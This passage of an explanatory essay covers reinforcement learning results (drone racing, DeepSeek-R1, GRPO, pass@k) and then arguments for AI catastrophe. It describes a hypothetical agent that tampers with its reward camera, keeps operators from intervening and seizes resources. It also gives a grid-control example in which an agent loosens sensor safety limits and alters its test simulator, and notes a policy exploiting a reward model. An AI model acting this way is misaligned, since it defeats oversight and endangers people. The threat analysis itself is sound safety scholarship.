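The policies in the top two rows performed almost equally well in simulation, but one was about five times better on the real hand. A high score in a simulator is therefore weak evidence about physical performance, even when the simulator includes some random variation.

The cube was harder. A full scramble took 43 successful turns and flips in a row, and the best policy managed this in 2 out of 10 trials. Those trials used a cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to judge the angles from camera images, it completed none of its 10 trials. The system was somewhat robust to conditions absent from its training. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or poked the cube with a plush giraffe.

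### Drone racing

The best physical results come from drone racing, where pilots fly small quadcopters through a series of gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) trained a system called Swift with PPO. A separate vision system estimated the drone's position and found the next gate, and a small policy network turned that information into flight commands. At each step, the policy received a reward for moving towards the gate, keeping it in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing.

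Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. That is far less than OpenAI Five needed, but this task gives feedback at every step and the policy takes only 31 numbers as input. The simulated drones also started at random gates, so training covered every part of the course from the outset. Random starts are easy to arrange in a simulator, and the convergence theorems assume something similar about starting states.

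Swift then needed real data. The team recorded about 50 seconds of flight, measured where the simulator's predictions went wrong, added those errors to the simulator and trained Swift for another 20 million steps. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

Swift was given the course in advance and had no information about its opponent. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The human pilots could keep flying after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not learned to do this.

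*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent success under tougher conditions. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organizers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and banned external tracking systems. The team used PPO to train a network with three layers of 64 neurons, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. They varied most properties of the simulated drone by tens of per cent during training. Their drone reached 28 metres per second and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

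The margin is a little hard to judge because the published results don't include finishing times for any of the three human opponents in their heats against the drone, or for the drone in the final. But the drone was clearly fast. It finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best times its last two opponents recorded in other heats were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds.

The drone's competence was narrow. Its vision system relied on the gates being rectangular, and it could not detect other drones. In a separate race where four autonomous drones flew at once, it hit another team's drone and finished third.

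### Where training from scratch fails

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make a long series of correct moves through traps before scoring anything. This is an example of the sparse-reward problem, and the game became notorious for how badly deep reinforcement learning algorithms played it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made progress by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Sovrano (2019), in *Combining Experience Replay with Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describes the method as PPO combined with this bonus.

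The bonus comes from two extra networks. One has fixed random weights and converts each observation into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions become accurate for scenes the agent has often visited and stay poor for new ones, so the prediction error can serve as a reward for novelty. With the bonus, the agent scored better than the average human, though it completed the first level only occasionally. Burda and colleagues believed that no earlier method, which would include plain PPO, had beaten the average human without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

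Rewarding novelty doesn't solve exploration in general. When Sovrano extended the method by replaying past experience, the balance between exploring and scoring seemed right in *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in some other games. Baker and colleagues compared training through competition at hide-and-seek with training on novelty rewards, and found that competition led to behaviour closer to skills people would recognize.

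Reliability is another weakness. Two runs of the same program can differ because of the random *seed*, the number that determines the initial weights and the sampled actions. The famous results provide little evidence of how often this matters, because Baker and colleagues plotted only three runs of their main experiment, and OpenAI Five was one long run with one repeat from scratch. These projects do document sensitivity to engineering choices such as batch size and data reuse, which fits the finding of Engstrom and colleagues that much of PPO's advantage came from code details.

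The skills also transfer poorly. Baker and colleagues tested whether playing hide-and-seek helped agents learn new tasks involving memory, navigation and construction. Agents that had played learned some of the tasks faster or reached a higher level than agents that had not, but the differences were "not drastic". On the robot hand, a block-turning policy that had earlier averaged 18.8 targets averaged only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again. They suspected that changes to the hand and the simulation were responsible.

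### Model-based rivals

An agent can learn more from each step of experience if it also learns a model of its environment. DreamerV3 learns to predict what will happen next and trains its policy on the predicted futures, so it can practise without taking more steps in the environment. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 handled over 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to collect diamonds, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025).

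Collecting diamonds in Minecraft and playing Dota involve action sequences of similar length, but OpenAI Five learned Dota with a shaped reward written by people who knew the game, and engineers adjusted the system for ten months. DreamerV3's strength is that it works on many different tasks without retuning. PPO has the more impressive record when a fast simulator can generate experience quickly and the goal is to perform one task as well as possible.

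Drone racing allows a closer comparison between a learned policy and a conventional controller, which uses a hand-built model of the drone to follow a precomputed path. In an idealized simulator, the controller flew faster laps than Swift. When Kaufmann and colleagues made the simulated aerodynamics or the position estimates more realistic, Swift could still finish a lap but the controller couldn't. Swift's PPO policy did better in this case because its training had included these modelling and position errors, while the controller relied on an inaccurate model of the drone.

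### Beyond the simulator

Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of it could run in parallel. Outside video games, that condition is almost always hard to meet. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* notes that running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often impractical, because someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Training a policy to run a company or win a war is harder still, because a simulator would have to include realistic people and a failed attempt in the real world cannot be reset.

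The robot hand and the drones worked in the physical world, but engineers could simulate their tasks closely, and separate programs tracked objects and, for the cube, chose the moves. These results show that policy-gradient training can bring a randomly initialized network to superhuman skill at a task with a good simulator and frequent feedback. They provide little evidence that the same method, without pretraining, would produce an agent that can pursue goals in the open world.

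## What do they add to a language model?

A pretrained language model already succeeds some of the time at a wide range of tasks, so it starts with far better coverage than a network with random weights. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's base model could answer 15.6 per cent of the questions in a hard mathematics competition. If a model has a 15.6 per cent chance of answering a particular question correctly and writes 16 answers, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one is right, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. The same kind of algorithm that needed shaped rewards and thousands of years of play in Dota 2 can therefore learn from a single reward at the end of each answer.

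### From preferences to checkable answers

Policy gradients first became important for language models as a way to make them follow instructions. To train InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI first had a model imitate answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to score well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than the larger one, so the training must mostly have changed how it used the knowledge it had.

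The weak point is the reward model, which is an imperfect copy of human judgement. DeepSeek saw a policy exploit one of these models. As training went on, the policy's helpfulness score kept rising while its performance in programming contests got worse.

The developer doesn't need a learned judge if a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Researchers call training with such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as one reason reinforcement learning became central to "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so the best public account of the method came from DeepSeek a few months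 later.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The base model, V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for using the tags, but none for the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, which in theory gets past the base model barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu described. In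 practice, it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was right, and policies could also exploit the model that scored the steps.

Each GRPO update used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, which makes about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. DeepSeek applied a weak KL penalty and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 updates, much like the resets that Huang and colleagues later analysed.

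The competition was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for high-school students. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that accuracy on it rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

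The answers also got much longer, and the model checked its own work more often. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after update 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged without anyone teaching it.

I'd put it more cautiously, for two reasons.

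DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length at update 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped then, so the higher limit may explain some of the late change. The pretraining text also contained a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure helped the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from.

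To test whether text from reasoning models was necessary for a large gain, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released before o1. It scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Such text evidently isn't necessary, though human writing also contains plenty of examples of people catching their own mistakes.

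R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek therefore built the second model, R1, in several stages:

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces programming contests (percentile among humans) | AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 80.4 | 24.7 |
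| Dev1 | Base model imitates thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 84.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 90.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model imitates 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 92.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 96.3 | 87.6 |

Dev3 surprisingly matched R1-Zero on the AIME by imitation alone. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the base model again, on data that included about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly from the checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning has produced a way of working, other models can copy it without going through the same training.

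Imitating another model's examples can even work better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-weight model reached 47.0 per cent on the AIME after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, but the same base model reached 72.6 per cent by imitating R1's examples. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion weights had produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the answers grew longer and more repetitive. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so size can't be the whole explanation. What the base model has already learned about the subject probably matters too, as the coverage theorems would suggest.

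The training took 147,000 chip hours on Nvidia H800s, including 101,000 for R1-Zero, and cost an estimated $294,000. These figures exclude the base model. DeepSeek had reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip hours, 19 times as many.

### Changes to GRPO

Later work has mostly changed how GRPO clips and averages its updates. Clipping allows rare tokens only small increases in probability. If the probability of "wait" rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token gets no further push until the next batch. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of 0.2, so a token in a good answer could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect. DeepSeek found that a low limit cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

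In *Lecture 4*, Lambert explains two newer solutions. CISPO still limits the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the gradient of the log-probability, so every token contributes. GSPO replaces the tokens' separate ratios with their geometric mean, which it uses for the whole answer. If an answer's three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the answer's ratio is 1.06, and the algorithm clips either the whole answer or none of it.

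GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the downward push it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

These are all policy-gradient algorithms, and with careful tuning PPO can do about as well as GRPO. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default value of a setting that controls how much it relies on the critic. PPO nearly matched GRPO when DeepSeek changed the setting to rely more on the final score. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), by October 2026 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was standard for improving mathematical reasoning, typically with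 GRPO or a close relative, DAPO.

### Which developers name their algorithm?

Developers that release their models' weights disclose their training methods most clearly. DeepSeek published GRPO and most of R1's settings. MiniMax published CISPO, and Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO. OpenAI said it trained InstructGPT with PPO, and said the same of ChatGPT when it launched that model in November 2022.

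OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally say that they use reinforcement learning to train their recent flagship models, but don't name the algorithm. It is reasonable to infer that they use policy gradients, since nearly all published recipes for reasoning models use them and OpenAI developed PPO. But a company could also rely heavily on other techniques, such as fine-tuning a model on its own best answers, without outsiders knowing. Applying evidence about GRPO from an open model to a closed one therefore requires assuming that their training is similar.

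### Does the training create new abilities?

The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve problems that were beyond the base model. It could also mean that the base model could already solve them occasionally and now does so reliably. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, then for one problem

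$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4 per cent.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each in a single attempt. After training, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from 99.4 to 50 per cent. With 35 or more attempts per problem, the base model does better.

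Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and image problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During a training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

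Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

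They also found that the base model assigned reasonable probability to the trained model's solutions, and that six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, performed similarly. But imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

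One likely cause of the narrowing is *entropy collapse*, which *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes as early overconfidence that weakens the model's exploration. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one approach, nearly all of its 256 attempts repeat that approach.

### Evidence against a fixed ceiling

Researchers at Nvidia challenged the conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and they reset the reference copy during training. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its starting model failed to solve however many attempts it had. The starting model wasn't a raw base model, since it had already learned to reason by imitating R1, but the result does show a policy going beyond its starting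 model.

Yuan and colleagues, also in 2025, ran a more controlled test with made-up operations on strings of letters. Their model first learned each operation separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, and it could also handle longer chains than any in that training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems didn't produce the same ability.

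*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that training improves steps the model can already manage, which makes long combinations possible. The 20-choice lock from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. The random policy's pass@1024 is only about 0.1 per cent, so a researcher would record the problem as unsolvable. If practice on shorter locks raises the chance of success at each step to 90 per cent, pass@1 on the full lock is 12 per cent. Training added no new steps, but it produced a result that nobody could have got from the original policy in practice.

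The choice of training problems therefore matters a great deal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model would need new reasoning to solve problems just beyond its reach, but it can't learn from them because every sampled answer fails and earns no reward. The paper argues for a curriculum that starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and gets harder as the model improves.

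Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly studied fairly ordinary training runs on mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well, so the trained models had less room to outperform the base models at large $k$. The positive results come from longer runs, unfamiliar tasks, or experiments in which the model had the component skills but could not yet combine them. Yue and colleagues suggested that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities. Researchers also disagree about what counts as "new", since any model that gives every token some probability can in principle produce any text.

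In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question of what RL adds to a language model as debated. The paper tests several explanations on the same pair of models by intervening on the base model's answers, and its subtitle describes the gain as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Even if the base model does set a ceiling, that would be limited reassurance about dangerous agents. A user can benefit from one success in 256 attempts only if something can identify it and the other 255 do no harm. An agent acting in the world often gets a single attempt. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a policy that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 0.5 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it 61 per cent of the time. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable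 can therefore turn an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

### How well does it scale?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is the most systematic public study of what more training buys. It used over 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to compare design choices, and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve. In the form given by the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$ is

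$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the level at which the curve flattens, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose $r_0$ is 20 per cent, $A$ is 60 per cent, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 1,000 chip hours. The pass rate is 40 per cent after 1,000 hours, 56 per cent after 10,000 and just under 60 per cent after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds about 3 points.

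"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combined existing techniques, including GRPO and CISPO, into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the final result. Developers can therefore forecast the pass rate on a given kind of problem, but they can infer little from the forecast about which other behaviours will appear.

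The level $A$ depends on the model and the training recipe. Longer answers and larger batches raised it, although they slowed learning at first. Model size had the largest effect. A larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then pass a model with 8 billion weights, so better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective and reduces the compute it needs.

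The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of training is inherently inefficient. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, each mark carries an average of 0.14 bits. The inefficiency grows with longer tasks, because the model has to do more work for each mark. By this reckoning, the 5.3 million marks for correctness in R1-Zero's training contained less than a megabyte of information.

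But R1-Zero improved enormously with that megabyte. Every mark bears directly on the task, whereas most of what a model learns from web text doesn't help it solve an equation. Bits per token are therefore a better guide to how much a model can learn from scratch than to how much it will improve, and reinforcement learning on a language model doesn't have to start from scratch. Developers can also get close to a full bit from each mark by choosing questions that the model gets right about half the time.

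Ord also argues that much of the gain comes from longer answers, which cost more every time anyone uses the model. DeepSeek's results partly support him. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per answer on average, and R1 wrote roughly ten times as many. But extra tokens alone weren't enough to match R1. Taking a majority vote over 64 GPT-4o answers to each AIME question raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, far below R1's 79.8.

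Slow feedback is harder to get around. DeepSeek said it had made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, but progress up to late 2026 doesn't show how efficient reinforcement learning is, because developers have changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and answer length all at once and rarely publish how much compute went into each.

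## Why might a very capable reward learner cause a catastrophe?

The arguments for catastrophe are about what an agent far more capable than OpenAI Five or DeepSeek-R1 would do if it were extremely good at getting reward. Being good at mathematics or drone racing doesn't by itself make a network dangerous. Whether policy gradients could train an agent that capable is a separate question.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent that must infer its goal from its rewards may conclude that the goal is the reward signal itself. It would then have a reason to take control of whatever delivers the signal. Their example uses a box and a camera.

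### The box and the camera

Imagine a box that accurately displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to build such a box, but assuming it exists sets aside the familiar problem of rewarding the wrong thing. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over a long future. Nobody can give it an accurate model of the whole world in advance, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

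At least two hypotheses fit its experience. Reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number that the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so no amount of past data can settle which is right. In an article for The Conversation, the same researchers describe a simple test, which is to put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera:

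| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper marked "1" in the way | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The paper refutes the box hypothesis. No similar test can reverse this, because every number reaches the agent through the camera. Tampering with the wire behind the camera could only replace the camera hypothesis with one about a later part of the channel.

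After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. If it only taped up the paper, someone would take it down or switch the agent off. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen made the same point about an agent that overwrites the memory cell holding its reward. The tampering works only until the operators notice, so a plan for maximizing long-run reward also has to keep the operators from intervening.

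The agent would also keep taking resources as long as they raised its chance of full reward for the next million years, even if only from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and protecting it uses energy. The agent would therefore compete with people for the energy they need to grow food and stay alive. If it won, the result would be a catastrophe, even though harming people was never its goal.

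### When the test is worth making

Some simple arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. The test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability $p$ and has $T$ steps left, the test is worth making when

$$0.4\,p\,T > 0.6, \quad\text{or}\quad T > 1.5/p.$$

This ignores the reward the agent would give up or risk by taking control, which could be very large. With $p$ at 1 in 100, the test is worth running if more than 150 steps remain. With $p$ at one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion steps must remain.

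The value of $p$ depends on the agent's *inductive bias*, which is how strongly it favours some hypotheses before it sees any data. One common bias favours simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, the agent should test it when about 1,500 steps remain. If it takes 30 more bits, the figure is about 1.6 billion steps. An agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers needs few extra bits to describe the camera hypothesis, so it is likely to give that hypothesis a higher probability.

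### The six assumptions

The argument has six assumptions. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely each is to fail. He supposed that at least ten groups run very advanced agents with long-term goals and make no effort to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately made the estimates generous to the optimists.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Cohen's estimate |
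|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment | The task is narrow enough to do well without them | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result | The agent is too cautious to try new things | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| 3. The agent has no large inductive bias against the camera hypothesis | The agent's world is very simple, such as a chess board | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
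| 4. Testing the two hypotheses is possible and cheap | The agent has a short horizon or has stopped learning | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| 5. With enough ways to act, the agent can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including taking control of its reward | Physical barriers rule it out | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| 6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at a game it is possible to win | No agent ever becomes that capable | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

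Cohen defends assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to find out what scores points. An agent that plays only chess doesn't need to do this, because it could win every game without considering where reward comes from. Cohen rejects the researcher Alex Turner's broader objection that trained policies wouldn't pursue reward at all.

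Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates assumption 2. It keeps many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For any unfamiliar plan, at least one model predicts a bad result, so the agent leaves the paper alone. Keeping a policy close to human behaviour might have a similar effect.

Assumption 3 fails most clearly in chess, where "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a board and stores the result in memory. Cohen expects this difference in simplicity to give less protection in economically valuable work, because most of that work requires a detailed model of the real world. He also expects developers to give their agents pretrained world models. A language model fits that description fairly well, because its training text covers computers, cameras and reinforcement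 learning.

The possible failure of assumption 4 matters most for today's systems, which usually run with fixed weights and so can't update them after an experiment. Cohen thinks continual learning will be too useful for most developers to give up. Even with fixed weights, a network with a memory can adapt within an episode. In the interview, Cohen describes a chatbot that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then try to control whether it receives those words, even if it has no explicit reward input.

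For assumption 5, Cohen proposes putting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only display text, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. He thinks this could work but doubts that many developers would go to the trouble. Assumption 6 is nearly true by definition, since he uses "dangerously advanced" to describe an AI that could take over the world if it tried. He doesn't claim that a human-level agent would threaten humanity, except by helping to build a stronger one.

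One agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cohen puts the chance that every very capable agent breaks at least one of them at 10 per cent. He adds the chances that laws, a powerful group or universal caution prevent the danger, and gets at most a 61 per cent chance of survival, which leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are his own judgements, and he offers no data for most of them. Peer review of the original paper supports the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion, but not the estimates.

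### A theorem about imperfect objectives

Cohen's agent goes wrong even though the box is perfect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a reward function that only approximates what its designer wants. Their agent can cause a catastrophe without tampering with its reward.

A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, while a *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate human actions. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they also leave the agent free to use methods nobody considered.

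The model has a true reward function $r^*$, which represents the designer's preferences, and a proxy $\hat r$, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the true value of the result with two baselines:

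- The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A network with random weights is the standard example.
- The *primordial value*, $\overline V$, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an objective chosen with no such information.

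The primordial value is assumed to be much lower than the other baseline. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, somewhere between the two. This definition is formal and relative, so it could include human extinction but also a very bad power cut.

A humanoid robot with random weights falls over and lies on the floor, where it can't do much damage. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to score well on it, and few of the possible arrangements would suit people. In the simplest version of the model, every policy and every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If 99 per cent of policies but only 0.1 per cent of outcomes are safe, choosing a policy at random is safe 99 per cent of the time, while maximizing an objective unrelated to safety is safe only 0.1 per cent of the time.

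The researchers therefore assume, rather than prove, that random behaviour is safe in this model, because they assume a gap and put the threshold inside it. Such a gap is fairly plausible for most physical settings, since causing enormous harm usually takes skill.

The theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, B\big).$$

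$I$ is the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards, in bits. $B$ is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as $B$ gets closer to zero. The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the agent can't bring about one safe outcome, the proxy has to guide it to another, and the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is roughly the number of alternatives the proxy must cover.

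If the threshold is 0.5 and $B$ is 0.001, the $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4,000 bits if $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a thousand, and 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, if it is one in a billion. A large company could probably collect even that much information.

Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far higher. In their main example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. They suggest that describing a single future in full might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of futures. But the proxy only has to pick out a safe future, not describe it in full. If one future in a thousand is acceptable, identifying an acceptable one takes about 10 bits. Their conclusion therefore holds only if acceptable futures are extraordinarily rare.

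The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into categories with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalizing in this way wouldn't help much, using an example in which the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if there were a broad category that the agent could nearly always reach, such as "the grid keeps running normally", the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ would fall to about 1. It is therefore crucial whether people could give an AI safe categories of that kind.

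In the grid example, suppose the proxy rewards the agent for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Sensors cause most outages by shutting equipment down to protect it, so the agent loosens their safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. A designer could forbid each of these tricks after seeing it, but would have to anticipate others it hasn't yet seen.

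All of this assumes a policy that *maximizes* the proxy reward. For a large network, the policy-gradient theorems guarantee only a small gradient, not a maximizing policy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained with early stopping and then deployed with fixed parameters don't explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective. Such systems might still behave as if they did, but the theorem doesn't show when.

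### What the agent would have to be able to do

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, makes a broader case with six premises. It argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build aligned agents, which pursue the goals people intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The report then argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

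Taken together, the three arguments call for six capabilities:

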